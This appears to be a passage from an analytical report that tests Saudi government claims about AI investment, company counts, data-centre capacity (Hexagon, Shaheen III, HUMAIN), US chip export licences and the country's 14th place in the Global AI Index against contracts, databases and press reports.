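A pledge is a public statement that someone intends to spend money. It usually has no legal force and may cover many years. Money is committed once a contract obliges someone to provide it, often in stages and on conditions. It is paid when it reaches the recipient. For example, a cloud company might announce a $1 billion data centre, sign a $200 million contract for the first building and pay the builder $50 million in the first year. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these amounts.

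The $14.9 billion from LEAP in 2025 belongs at the pledge end of this scale. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) describes it as "investments and projects" in AI announced on the conference's first day. Some of it may already have been under contract, but MCIT does not report that part separately. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia's Intelligent Era* lists Microsoft (more than $2 billion) and Salesforce ($500 million), along with Groq, among LEAP's larger announcements over the years. Such companies typically spend these sums on their own buildings, equipment and staff, which can be good for the Saudi economy but does not put capital into a Saudi AI company.

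MCIT also described the $14.9 billion differently on the two occasions. On the day of the conference, it said the sum was for the AI sector. Later, it described the sum as investments in "AI and emerging technologies" and did not mention projects. Neither description is obviously wrong, since an AI data centre is also an emerging technology project, but they give different impressions of how much of the money was for AI.

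The figures for LEAP 2026 are smaller but more useful, because MCIT divided some of them by type. Announcements on the third day came to $857 million, of which about $293 million was venture capital, according to MCIT. Nine funding rounds and investments in companies made up $126.15 million of the venture capital, and the remaining $166.7 million was for a new investment fund and the expansion of a financing fund.

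Money in a fund has not yet reached a company. Ula Capital, for instance, launched a $100 million fund with the South Korean firm FuturePlay to connect investors and technology companies in the two countries. The managers of such a fund collect commitments from its backers, then choose companies over several years. If officials count both the fund at its launch and each investment it makes, they count the same money twice.

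MCIT could correctly report $857 million of announcements that day, but only $126 million, about 15%, went to named companies. Not all of that was for AI. The nine recipients included Hazen.ai and Abwab.ai, but also FlyAkeed, a travel company, and Sayarah, an online car marketplace. Working out how much AI companies received would require checking each of the nine rounds.

Other Saudi events publish similar totals. The governor of PIF said that participants in the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, had signed about $250 billion of agreements over nine editions, according to Semafor's *Saudi investment deals focus on AI*. Semafor's list for the ninth edition, in October 2025, includes an $11 billion deal in which Aramco leased out gas facilities and leased them back. Aramco had completed that deal, so the money was more certain than most pledges. But the deal also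 raised cash from existing facilities, so the total value of signed agreements gives little indication of how much new investment to expect.

Company accounts and construction records could show how much of an old pledge has been paid. MCIT could show this more easily by publishing the pledges made at each LEAP with the amount spent to date, and it has a good reason to do so if most of them were kept. Without such a list, outsiders can only follow the largest projects one by one.

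### How many AI companies there are

The number of companies depends on definitions as much as the amount of money does. AI in Arabia lists an official count of 664 data and AI companies alongside the $9.1 billion. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi AI Sector Surges With 240% Growth In Company Registrations* gives more than 19,600, almost thirty times as many. The higher count comes from commercial registrations, which rose from 7,262 in 2022 to over 14,500 in 2024.

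A commercial registration records that a business exists and which activities it may carry out. A consultancy or software reseller can list AI among its activities before it has an AI product, a customer or an employee who works on AI. Registering is cheap, and listing a fashionable activity may help a company win business later, so registrations can rise much faster than the industry grows. They are therefore better evidence of interest in AI than of the industry's growth. MENA Startup Digest treats them as a "clear return" on the state's strategic investments, but that claim would require evidence that the companies earn money.

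The count of 664 is presumably based on a stricter test, such as whether data or AI is a company's main business. Nobody can repeat the count unless SDAIA publishes that test. If the number is right, it is more than double the national strategy's target of 300 start-ups for 2030, though it may include established companies and the Saudi offices of foreign ones. The $9.1 billion averages $13.7 million per company, nearly four times MAGNiTT's average deal. MAGNiTT recorded 68 transactions in 2025, so at most about one in ten of the 664 companies can have raised venture funding that year. Either most of them grow without outside investors, or they are very small.

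### The World Bank's top ten

In August 2026 MCIT publicized what looks like independent support from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the bank's first comprehensive study of what AI means for developing economies. According to MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026), the report places the Kingdom among the top ten countries for private AI investment. The article gives no amount, exact rank, year or data source. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026) appeared the next day and opens with almost the same sentence, so it adds no confirmation.

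The World Bank probably took the ranking from another organisation, as it does with much of its data. The source may be the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that compares countries by private AI investment. The World Bank cites the index's 2025 edition in the first chapter of its own report, which makes this plausible but not certain. Readers can start checking with the World Bank's list of datasets for its report, arranged by chapter and figure.

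If the $9.1 billion comes from Stanford's data, those data can be used to check it roughly. The 2026 edition puts private AI investment in 2025 at $344.7 billion worldwide, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That leaves $46.4 billion for all other countries. At most five of them could have received $9.1 billion or more, so a country with that amount would rank seventh at worst. If Saudi Arabia ranked eighth, ninth or tenth, its private investment, as Stanford measures it, was below $9.1 billion.

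MCIT wrote "top 10". If Saudi Arabia had come fifth, the ministry would probably have written "top five", so the wording is weak evidence of a lower place and a smaller amount. Under these figures, the tenth country could have received at most $5.8 billion, and probably received much less.

The ranking suggests that MAGNiTT's $235 million is incomplete. Single AI companies in Britain, France, Germany and Canada have raised more than that in one round, so it would almost certainly not put Saudi Arabia in the top ten. The World Bank's source therefore seems to include something that MAGNiTT does not, perhaps investment in HUMAIN or large rounds by companies that MAGNiTT places in another sector. The ranking is the best outside evidence for a total in the billions, but it supports a broad definition of AI investment more than it supports the $9.1 billion figure.

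The Saudi government also took part in preparing the report. Alswaha, whose ministry publicised the ranking, sat on the report's high-level advisory panel. The panel's ten members also included ministers from Morocco and Nigeria, senior officials from India and South Korea, a Google executive and a United Nations envoy. The Saudi Competitiveness and Business Center and a World Bank knowledge hub in the Kingdom hosted consultation sessions. MCIT mentions all of this in its own article as a sign of the Kingdom's standing.

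World Bank staff wrote the report, and an advisory seat would not normally give a minister any say over a ranking calculated from someone else's data. The panel is more likely to have influenced which countries' policies the report used as examples. MCIT's article cites the report's data on AI talent and says the report speaks approvingly of Saudi tax incentives for data centres and an SDAIA data platform. Such descriptions depend more than a ranking does on what the staff heard in consultations.

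The report is also a strange source to cite for the value of large AI investments. The World Bank argues that most developing economies can gain more by adopting existing tools and adapting them to local needs than by building everything themselves. In the foreword, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, recommends small applications used widely across an economy over big investments in language models at a few firms. Saudi Arabia is richer than the countries he mainly has in mind and can afford the more expensive route. But by the report's reasoning, a high rank for investment would not show that Saudi businesses or public services benefit from AI.

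### The 56% rise in government spending

The announcement's other financial claim is that government spending on emerging technologies, a wider category than AI, rose by more than 56% in 2024. SPA gave no amounts, so the increase could have been from 100 million riyals to 156 million, or from 10 billion to 15.6 billion.

Here too, SDAIA's September 2024 report contains a likely predecessor. Ajel quotes the report as giving a compound annual growth rate of 59% for spending on emerging technologies, including AI, between 2019 and 2023. SDAIA took that number from a 2023 report by the Digital Government Authority, which oversees the state's digital services. The rate is the constant yearly growth that would lead from the 2019 value to the 2023 value, a 6.4-fold increase over four years.

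Telecom Review called this exponential growth, but the rate depends heavily on the starting point and doesn't show how much was spent. Spending in 2019, the year before the national AI strategy, was probably low. If it was 100 million riyals, the 2023 total was only about 640 million, or $170 million. If it was a billion, the total was 6.4 billion.

SPA's wording suggests that the 56% is the rise from 2023 to 2024. Because the two rates are similar, it may instead be the compound annual rate for 2019 to 2024, which someone shortened to "in 2024" when updating the text. In that case, spending rose by about 45% in 2024 itself. This second reading is a guess. Under either reading, spending in 2024 would be nine or ten times its 2019 level, but only the Digital Government Authority's underlying table, with amounts in riyals, would show whether that is a lot of money.

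### The state budget and PIF

The state's ability to keep raising this spending depends partly on its finances. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Budget Statement FY2026* projects a deficit of 165.4 billion riyals, about $44 billion. The $9.1 billion is about 34 billion riyals, a fifth of that deficit. The ministry sets out expenditure by sector, so the cost of AI is spread across the budgets of many public bodies, and the deficit does not show whether AI spending is rising or falling. With a deficit, however, any increase has to come from borrowing, reserves or cuts elsewhere.

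The budget also predates the Iranian attacks of March 2026. War can increase revenue by raising the price of oil, but it can also damage oil facilities, interrupt exports and increase defence costs. The projection therefore shows what the government planned for the Year of AI before the fighting, and is a weak guide to the actual result.

Although the state owns PIF, the fund is financially separate from the ministries and puts its own capital into companies such as HUMAIN. Its AI investments would therefore not normally appear in the 56% or the budget deficit. This omission matters because PIF and its affiliates backed many of the AI agreements the Kingdom announced in early 2025, according to Deloitte. Ministries could raise AI spending while PIF cut its own by much more, or the reverse.

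PIF has also had less freedom to spend than the size of the announcements suggests. *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* describes Saudi plans to refocus spending after low oil prices and delays to flagship projects. Lopez, the analyst it quotes, expected 2026 to be "another tough year" for funds that depend on oil. A tighter budget does not necessarily mean less for AI, because PIF could save on construction projects and protect HUMAIN. Official statements suggest this, including a September 2026 SPA report on the fund's investments, which Arab News ran as *PIF accelerates Saudi Arabia’s global AI leadership through strategic investments and infrastructure* (2026). However, that report is a statement of priorities from the state's own news agency. A year-by-year record of what PIF has paid into HUMAIN would be much better evidence, and would also show whether state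 capital accounts for most of the $9.1 billion.

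## Construction, power and chip records: what computing capacity exists

Of the two computing projects in the announcement, the Shaheen III supercomputer is running and the Hexagon data centre is under construction. Officials laid Hexagon's foundation stone on 1 January 2026. Almost ten weeks later, SPA wrote that the Kingdom had launched it, but the first phase is due for completion in December 2029. HUMAIN, which the announcement doesn't mention, has AI chips in service and customers using them. But the Nvidia-based cloud it opened in September 2026 had 1.1 MW of capacity, less than a thousandth of the 1,900 MW it aims to have by 2030.

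### How to read a figure in megawatts

Some owners give a data centre's capacity as only the power that reaches the computers, which engineers call the IT load. Others include cooling and losses in the electrical equipment. The ratio of total power to IT load is the centre's power usage effectiveness. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an analysis by the investor site Nexithon Technologies, reports that the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, asks borrowers to aim for a ratio of 1.4 or lower. At 1.4, 25 MW of IT load needs 35 MW from the grid. Saudi officials don't specify which measure their totals use, so small differences between the totals mean little.

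A newspaper could call a project a "100 MW data centre" at any stage, so it also matters how far the project has got. At the planning stage, a developer may have only a partner and a plot of land (HUMAIN has said it holds more than 200 plots). A construction contract commits money and usually leaves a record that outsiders can find. The finished building needs a substation and a line to the grid, and then chips. The most advanced chips come from American companies, which need their government's permission to export them. The centre earns nothing until customers pay for computing time, and the project can stall at any point before then.

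For AI, the number of chips is often more informative than the power, and HUMAIN's plans allow a rough conversion between the two. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced up to 84 MW for about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculations), or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At this rate, 25 MW would serve about 8,000 chips. The rate varies by chip model, from about 2.3 kilowatts for the Blackwell chips in the plan to 3.3 for the newer Vera Rubin chips, so 25 MW could serve between 7,500 and 10,700 chips.

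### Hexagon

SDAIA's president hosted the foundation ceremony for the Hexagon data centre in Riyadh, as Arab News' *Foundation stone laid for Saudi govt data center in Riyadh* (2026) reports from SPA. The site covers 30 million square feet, about 2.8 square kilometres. In January SPA said Hexagon would be the largest government data centre with a Tier IV rating, but by March it had dropped the Tier IV condition. Tier IV is the highest grade awarded by the Uptime Institute, an advisory organisation, and means roughly that no single breakdown should stop the computers.

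The announcement is accurate if "launched" means only that SDAIA had started the project. But most readers would think the centre had opened, because the word appears in a list of achievements, next to a supercomputer that scientists already use.

MEED Projects' *SDAIA* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of Middle Eastern construction contracts, lists a $267 million first-phase contract, awarded in October 2025 and due for completion in December 2029. The main contractor is AB Tech For Information Technology, part of the PIF-backed group Albawani. The work includes a Tier IV data centre, but also offices, meeting rooms, a cafeteria, landscaping and car parks.

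A second entry with the same short title, MEED Projects' *SDAIA* (2026), covers the whole project. It puts the cost at $2.7 billion and shows a contract value of zero for the remaining $2.43 billion, so in January SDAIA had a builder for about a tenth of Hexagon by value. If capacity were proportional to cost, the first phase would provide about 48 MW of the 480 MW total. That is only a guess, because MEED Projects gives no separate capacity for the phase, and early phases often include roads and shared buildings, which add cost but no computing.

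Both entries give December 2029 as the completion date. That seems reasonable for the first phase, which has a contractor, but ambitious for the other nine tenths. The entries date from January 2026, so they don't reflect the Iranian attacks that followed or any contracts SDAIA has signed since.

The database also repeats the official description of Hexagon as the world's largest government-run data facility, one sentence after describing it as something SDAIA "is planning" to build. Someone looking for independent support for SPA's claim could easily quote the "world's largest" description and miss the sentence before it.

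### The national total

MCIT put the capacity of all data centres in the Kingdom at 68 MW in 2021, 440 MW in 2025 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. Alswaha, the communications minister, had cited similar growth in February, from under 80 MW to over 440 MW, in MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026). Almost sevenfold growth in about four years is impressive, even from a small base. It is also better supported by evidence than Hexagon, and the announcement could have used it instead.

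Hexagon's planned 480 MW is slightly more than the capacity of all the data centres in the country combined. National capacity rose by 27 MW in the first quarter, so no centre of that size opened in that period.

The 467 MW covers data centres of every kind, including those that store bank records, run government websites and carry telephone traffic. MCIT does not say how much of it supplies AI chips. A data centre built for ordinary servers can't easily switch to AI work, because AI chips use more power in less space and often need liquid cooling. The national total is therefore an upper limit on Saudi AI capacity in early 2026, which was probably far lower.

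The largest AI data centre now operating is Colossus 2, in the United States. In September, the research group Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 MW in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about twice the Saudi total for data centres of all kinds, and almost twice what Hexagon would supply when complete. Hexagon could still become the largest government data centre, but that record is less demanding than it sounds because governments rarely build at the scale of AI companies.

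### Shaheen III

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the Shaheen III supercomputer for King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. Scientists use it for large calculations, such as climate simulations, and increasingly for AI research. One part uses conventional processors, and another uses about 2,800 Nvidia chips.

There is good evidence that the university's supercomputer works. By 2025 it was on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers that requires owners to run a standard calculation and submit the measured speed. Its capacity goes mainly to the university and its research partners, so it does little for a Saudi company that wants to rent AI computing. The Nvidia part of the machine would draw under 9 MW even at 3.1 kilowatts per chip, which is probably too high for this older model.

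### What HUMAIN has in service

HUMAIN announced its Nvidia cloud during LEAP, the technology conference in Riyadh. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reported on 1 September that the cloud had 1.1 MW in operation, with more than 90% of it in use, and that HUMAIN planned to reach 35.1 MW by 2027. At 2.3 kW per chip, 1.1 MW can power about 470 Blackwell chips. That is enough for a ministry to run useful services or for a company to adapt an existing model. Colossus 2 has about 860 times as much power as HUMAIN's cloud had in operation.

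The only customer named at the launch was the Ministry of Commerce, which uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. The 90% figure is weak evidence that demand exceeds supply, though Middle East AI News treated it as confirmation. One or two customers could fill a cluster this small, and the ministry belongs to the same state that controls HUMAIN. The same figure at 35 MW would be much stronger evidence.

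HUMAIN's total operating capacity is larger than 1.1 MW, because it also runs chips from other makers. On 31 August, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that systems with AMD's MI355X chips and Cisco's networking were serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. The companies do not seem to have published the size of these systems, so HUMAIN's total is unknown.

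A third group of systems uses accelerators from Qualcomm. According to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), the American company Adobe was to be the first global software firm to move AI work onto HUMAIN's infrastructure, beginning with captioning data for the region. Adobe's choice is better evidence that HUMAIN is competitive than a Saudi ministry's would be, since Adobe can buy computing anywhere. But Adobe is also a partner of HUMAIN in other ways, so it may have had reasons besides price and quality.

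These systems came into service more slowly, or at a smaller scale, than HUMAIN first suggested. In 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Bloomberg that sites in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips*. By September HUMAIN was reporting 1.1 MW for its Nvidia cloud. The comparison is imperfect because 100 MW was a maximum, the 1.1 MW excludes the AMD systems, and a building may have power for 100 MW before it has the chips to use it. Even so, if close to 200 MW of computing had been running, HUMAIN would surely have said so at LEAP.

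### What HUMAIN has planned or under contract

The October agreement with Nvidia is the most detailed of HUMAIN's plans. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes two phases. HUMAIN would begin installing 14 MW of Blackwell systems, about 6,000 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. It would add 70 MW of Vera Rubin systems, about 21,000 chips, in mid-2027, subject to final agreements.

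The second phase includes 20 MW for HUMAIN's own cloud and 50 MW for a US customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes as unnamed. So about 60% of the 84 MW plan would serve an American company. That would bring revenue into the Kingdom and suggests that foreign buyers take HUMAIN seriously, but it would leave much less computing for Saudi ministries, universities and start-ups than the headline figure implies.

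HUMAIN did not say whether the 84 MW was in addition to its earlier targets, but only the 50 MW for the US customer appears to be new. The 1.1 MW in operation in September, the 14 MW of Blackwell systems and the 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems for HUMAIN's cloud add up to 35.1 MW, the target HUMAIN had announced at LEAP seven weeks earlier.

The table sets out HUMAIN's main projects by stage.

| Project | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 |
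|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | 1.1 MW | In service since September, if not earlier |
| AMD systems | Not published | In service since August, if not earlier |
| Nvidia Blackwell expansion | 14 MW | Installation due to begin in the last quarter |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 70 MW | Planned for mid-2027, final agreements pending |
| Data centres by Al Moammar Information Systems | 250 MW | Construction contract |
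| Oxagon, in NEOM, with DataVolt | 100 MW, in a planned first phase of 360 MW | In development, first capacity due in late 2027 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender |
| Data centre with xAI | More than 500 MW | Announced |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1,000 MW by 2030 | Announced |

The rows can't be added up. Chips in one row may go into a building in another, so the same megawatt may appear twice.

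Some of the construction is under firm contract. Nexithon Technologies reports that Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor, had its order raised from 50 MW to 250 MW, at a value of more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion). A contract of that size is much stronger evidence that capacity will be built than a partnership announcement, because the contractor can expect payment for its work, though HUMAIN could still slow or reduce the work.

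The Riyadh project is at an earlier stage. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported on 16 October that HUMAIN was inviting bids for the Al-Saad facility, at an estimated cost of $1 billion. At the time of a tender there is no contractor, and the client can still change the design or withdraw. The estimate works out to $10 million per megawatt, close to the $9.4 million implied by the Al Moammar contract. Hexagon's $2.7 billion for 480 MW is only $5.6 million per megawatt. Ordinary government computing needs less cooling than AI chips, which could explain the difference, or Hexagon's budget may leave something out.

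The cloud company Nebius may take up to 50 MW of capacity from late 2027 at Oxagon, an industrial zone in the planned city of NEOM. Nexithon Technologies calls this HUMAIN's first real sign of demand. It is a good sign because Nebius sells computing to others and must believe it can find customers for the capacity, but a framework for "up to" 50 MW leaves open how much Nebius has to buy.

Reports of HUMAIN's long-term target also differ. In September, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) put it at 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 MW) by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In November, Arab News put it at 3 gigawatts by 2030. The 1.9-gigawatt figure refers to AI computing capacity and the 3-gigawatt figure to data-centre capacity, so HUMAIN may be counting IT load in one case and total power in the other. However, the ratio between them is almost 1.6, which would be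 poor efficiency for new buildings, so HUMAIN may instead have raised its target.

Either target would require much faster construction. Saudi Arabia as a whole added about 93 MW a year between 2021 and 2025. HUMAIN alone would have to add about 475 MW a year to reach 1,900 MW by the end of 2030, or about 750 MW a year to reach 3,000 MW. Colossus 2 shows that a single site can hold close to a gigawatt, so this is physically possible, but it would require far more money, chips and customers than HUMAIN has secured so far.

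### The November loans

On 8 November Infra agreed to lend HUMAIN up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) in two loans, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026). One, of up to $293 million, is for buying and installing GPUs with about 25 MW of IT load. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could support data centres with up to 1 GW of IT load.

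The first loan works out at roughly $37,000 per chip, since 25 MW serves about 8,000 chips at 3.1 kilowatts each. That is a believable price for an advanced AI chip, though it may not cover all the surrounding equipment. HUMAIN could pay for the rest from the 9.9 billion riyals in cash that Aramco is contributing in 2026 for a 49% stake.

The second loan has the larger headline figure but is weaker evidence of computing capacity. It covers grid equipment for 1 gigawatt at about $0.37 million per megawatt, while chips cost $11.7 million per megawatt. Filling the gigawatt with chips at that rate would cost about another $11.7 billion, roughly 18 times the value of both loans together, and HUMAIN would also have to pay for the buildings.

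Nexithon Technologies interprets the order of spending as a sign that HUMAIN expects power connections to soon be harder to get than chips. This is plausible, since substations and transmission lines take years to build and a data centre is useless without a connection. But a simpler reason to buy connections early is that they are cheap. HUMAIN can prepare for a gigawatt, see whether customers arrive, and lose comparatively little if they do not. The loan therefore shows that HUMAIN wants the option to build at this scale, but it is much weaker evidence that it will do so.

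The loans follow a non-binding framework from January 2026 for up to 4.5 billion riyals and 250 MW. Signed agreements now cover a little over half of that maximum sum. The parties have not disclosed how much HUMAIN has drawn, the interest rate or the length of the loans. Infra's published rules provide some assurance of demand, since they require customers for at least half of a project's capacity by the time the financing closes. But the rules also accept customers in "advanced negotiation", which an optimistic developer could claim fairly easily.

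### Which chips the United States has licensed, and which have arrived

Saudi data centres depend on American export policy. The US Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the most advanced Blackwell model, provided it meets security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received the same allowance. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the approval to 19 November 2025.

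At 2.3 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would need roughly 80 to 110 MW, far more than HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud was using in September 2026. The size of the licence therefore does not explain the slow start, though its conditions might if they took months to meet.

On the day of the approval, HUMAIN said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, to be divided between Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. The licence covers about 6% of that number, though chips installed in the United States would not need a licence. It may not cover the October plan either. That plan's 27,000 chips are fewer than the 35,000 allowed, but the allowance is counted in GB300 equivalents, and each Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300 and would presumably count for more than one.

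Deliveries are harder to trace. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) quotes a LinkedIn post from the end of December 2025 in which Amin announced that a first shipment of Nvidia chips had arrived. He gave no quantity, and wrote that everything would be "up and running before the start of the new year". HUMAIN launched the cloud eight months later. It also develops language models, so it may have used the chips for its own work in the meantime.

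Nvidia described the first stage of its May 2025 agreement with HUMAIN as a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, part of a plan for up to 500 MW over five years. Running all 18,000 chips would take around 40 MW or more. The only operating capacity HUMAIN has reported for Nvidia systems is enough for about 470 chips. HUMAIN could have received thousands more that it has not yet installed or that it keeps outside its cloud. The reports it owes the Commerce Department under the licence would probably show whether it has, but they are not public.

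Saudi Arabia also has less secure access to chips than the UAE. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted export category, A:5, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia was still outside that category in September. Mohammed Soliman, a technology policy analyst quoted by Hancock that month, saw HUMAIN's search for outside investors partly as preparation for a similar arrangement.

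By November the outlook had become less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personally promoted the company's business in the Gulf, was leaving, and members of Congress were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who expected Nvidia to honour its existing contracts but announce fewer new ones. If he is right, HUMAIN will probably get the chips it needs for 2027. Its targets for 2030 depend on licences the US government has yet to grant.

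### The Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions

A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a company such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computing capacity. A region inside Saudi Arabia matters to banks and public bodies that must keep their data in the country, and it shortens delays for other users.

Microsoft (2026) said on 31 August that Saudi Arabia East, its cloud region in the Eastern Province, would be available to customers in November. The region has three availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from one another. A date so close is fairly good evidence that the buildings were nearly ready, but it doesn't confirm that the region opened on time. Any Azure customer could check by trying to set up a service there.

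Amazon said its AWS cloud region in Saudi Arabia, a $5.3 billion project announced in 2024, would launch in December 2026. MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) repeats Amazon's statement almost word for word, so the two count as one source. The region does not seem to have opened by 5 December, but most of the month remained, so this does not indicate a delay.

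A separate project, an "AI Zone" that AWS is developing with HUMAIN, appears to have shrunk or slowed. In late 2025, AWS planned to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips there, according to the Saudi Gazette. At 3.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 465 MW. The commitment in the September 2026 statement is up to 50 MW by 2028, enough for about 16,000 chips, some of them Amazon's own. The 150,000-chip plan had no deadline, so AWS may still intend to complete it. But MCIT presented the 50 MW as part of an "expanded" collaboration, a description that the earlier figure gives reason to doubt.

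### The war and the building schedules

The war with Iran gave investors reason to worry about Gulf data centres, which are large, expensive and impossible to move. HUMAIN told Bloomberg in early September that its timeline was still on track despite the war, Hancock reports. This assurance covers only HUMAIN's own plans, not any damage or delay the fighting caused elsewhere in the Gulf. HUMAIN also had strong reason to sound confident, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking $2.5 billion from investors for new data centres.

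Contracts and tenders are better evidence, and they show that work continued. HUMAIN invited bids for Al-Saad in October and borrowed for chips and substations in November. Amazon and Microsoft confirmed opening dates for the end of the year. A developer that expected the war to stop construction would probably have delayed new commitments.

It is harder to tell whether the war delayed anything. The 2025 schedule called for up to 200 MW to open in Riyadh and Dammam between April and June 2026, soon after the March attacks, and HUMAIN's September figures fell far short of that. Fighting can hold up shipments, raise insurance costs and keep foreign engineers away. But the schedule was very ambitious for a company founded in May 2025, and the first Nvidia chips had arrived only at the end of December, so HUMAIN might well have missed it even without the war. MCIT's national figures could help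 once they cover the rest of 2026, but the latest are for the first quarter and include only the beginning of the fighting.

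## International rankings: what 14th place measures

Saudi Arabia ranked 14th of 83 countries in the Global AI Index that Tortoise Media, a British news company, published in September 2024. The announcement gives the same rank but dates it to 2025. Saudi Arabia came first for government strategy and seventh for commercial activity, so it must have ranked below 14th in at least some of the other areas.

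### How a composite index works

A composite index combines many statistics into one score for each country. Its makers first choose indicators, such as research papers per million people or money invested in start-ups. They convert each indicator to a common scale, because papers and dollars can't be added together. Then they multiply each converted value by a weight, add up the results, and rank countries by their totals.

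A common scaling method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. If countries publish between 50 and 1,050 AI papers per million people, a country with 300 scores 25, because 300 is a quarter of the way from 50 to 1,050.

The table shows an invented example with two countries and three indicators, already scaled.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Government strategy | 90 | 40 |
| Research | 25 | 60 |
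| Private investment | 35 | 55 |
| Total if strategy counts for 50% and the others for 25% each | 60 | 49 |
| Total if strategy counts for 20% and the others for 40% each | 42 | 54 |

Country A ranks first with the first set of weights and Country B with the second, although neither country has changed. If research and investment share the remaining weight equally, A ranks first whenever strategy counts for more than about 35%. The makers can't settle the choice between 20% and 50% by calculation, because it depends on what they want the index to measure.

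Stanford University deals with this problem by letting users adjust the weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. A panel of experts sets the default weights, and users can see how changing them affects each country's rank.

A total score also doesn't show how a country earned it, so two countries with neighbouring ranks may have little in common. BBVA Research's *DiGiX 2026* (2026), a digital ranking of 96 economies by a Spanish bank's research department, notes that some countries score well through infrastructure and regulation and others through the use of technology by companies or government.

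### What goes into the Global AI Index

Tortoise sorts its indicators into three pillars and seven sub-pillars. Implementation covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment. Innovation covers research and development, and investment covers government strategy and commercial activity. According to Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), Tortoise's index is one of the few that cover how countries govern AI as well as how they develop and adopt it.

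Most of the data come from elsewhere. For the 2023 edition, Tortoise used 28 public and private sources as well as information from governments, according to Upadhyay's *Global AI Index in a Glance*. Some indicators measure a country's total AI capacity, which favours large countries. Others measure capacity relative to population or the size of the economy, which lets small countries compete. Security Informed calls these two types scale and intensity. The weight given to each type is another choice that can change the ranking.

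Tortoise sets the index's weights after consulting experts. HIIT's *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index* reports this for an earlier edition, which had 143 indicators. The method is sensible, but different experts would probably have produced a somewhat different ranking. The number of indicators has also changed between editions, so the index doesn't measure exactly the same thing each time.

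| Edition | Countries | Indicators | Saudi rank overall | Saudi rank for government strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, June 2023 | 62 | 111 | 31st | 1st |
| Fifth, September 2024 | 83 | 122 | 14th | 1st |

Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia leads world in public sector AI adoption* reports that the Kingdom rose from 31st to 14th. It probably either improved in areas other than government strategy, where it already ranked first in 2023, or scored better on the new indicators than it would have on the old ones. Only recalculating the 2023 scores with the 2024 indicators would show how much each contributed. The addition of 21 countries cannot explain the rise, because a new country can only lower Saudi Arabia's rank or leave it unchanged.

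Cesareo and White write in *Global AI Index*, Tortoise's page on its method, that the government strategy sub-pillar "gauges the depth of commitment from national governments". It covers national strategies and spending commitments. Saudi Arabia is well placed to score highly because it has a published strategy with numerical targets, an authority devoted to AI, and a habit of announcing large investments. A government can earn much of its score here before anyone has built a data centre or trained a researcher. In 2023, Saudi Arabia ranked first in the world on this sub-pillar but finished only halfway down the overall list, which suggests that the sub-pillar has limited influence on the total.

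Eye of Riyadh's *Saudi Arabia ranks 14th in Global AI Index, 1st in Arab world* (2024) reports that the country placed seventh for commercial activity, which is surprisingly high given how little venture capital Saudi AI companies raised in 2024. The sub-pillar covers business initiatives as well as start-ups and investment, so Tortoise may have counted large corporate projects or defined funding broadly, as SDAIA probably did for the $9.1 billion.

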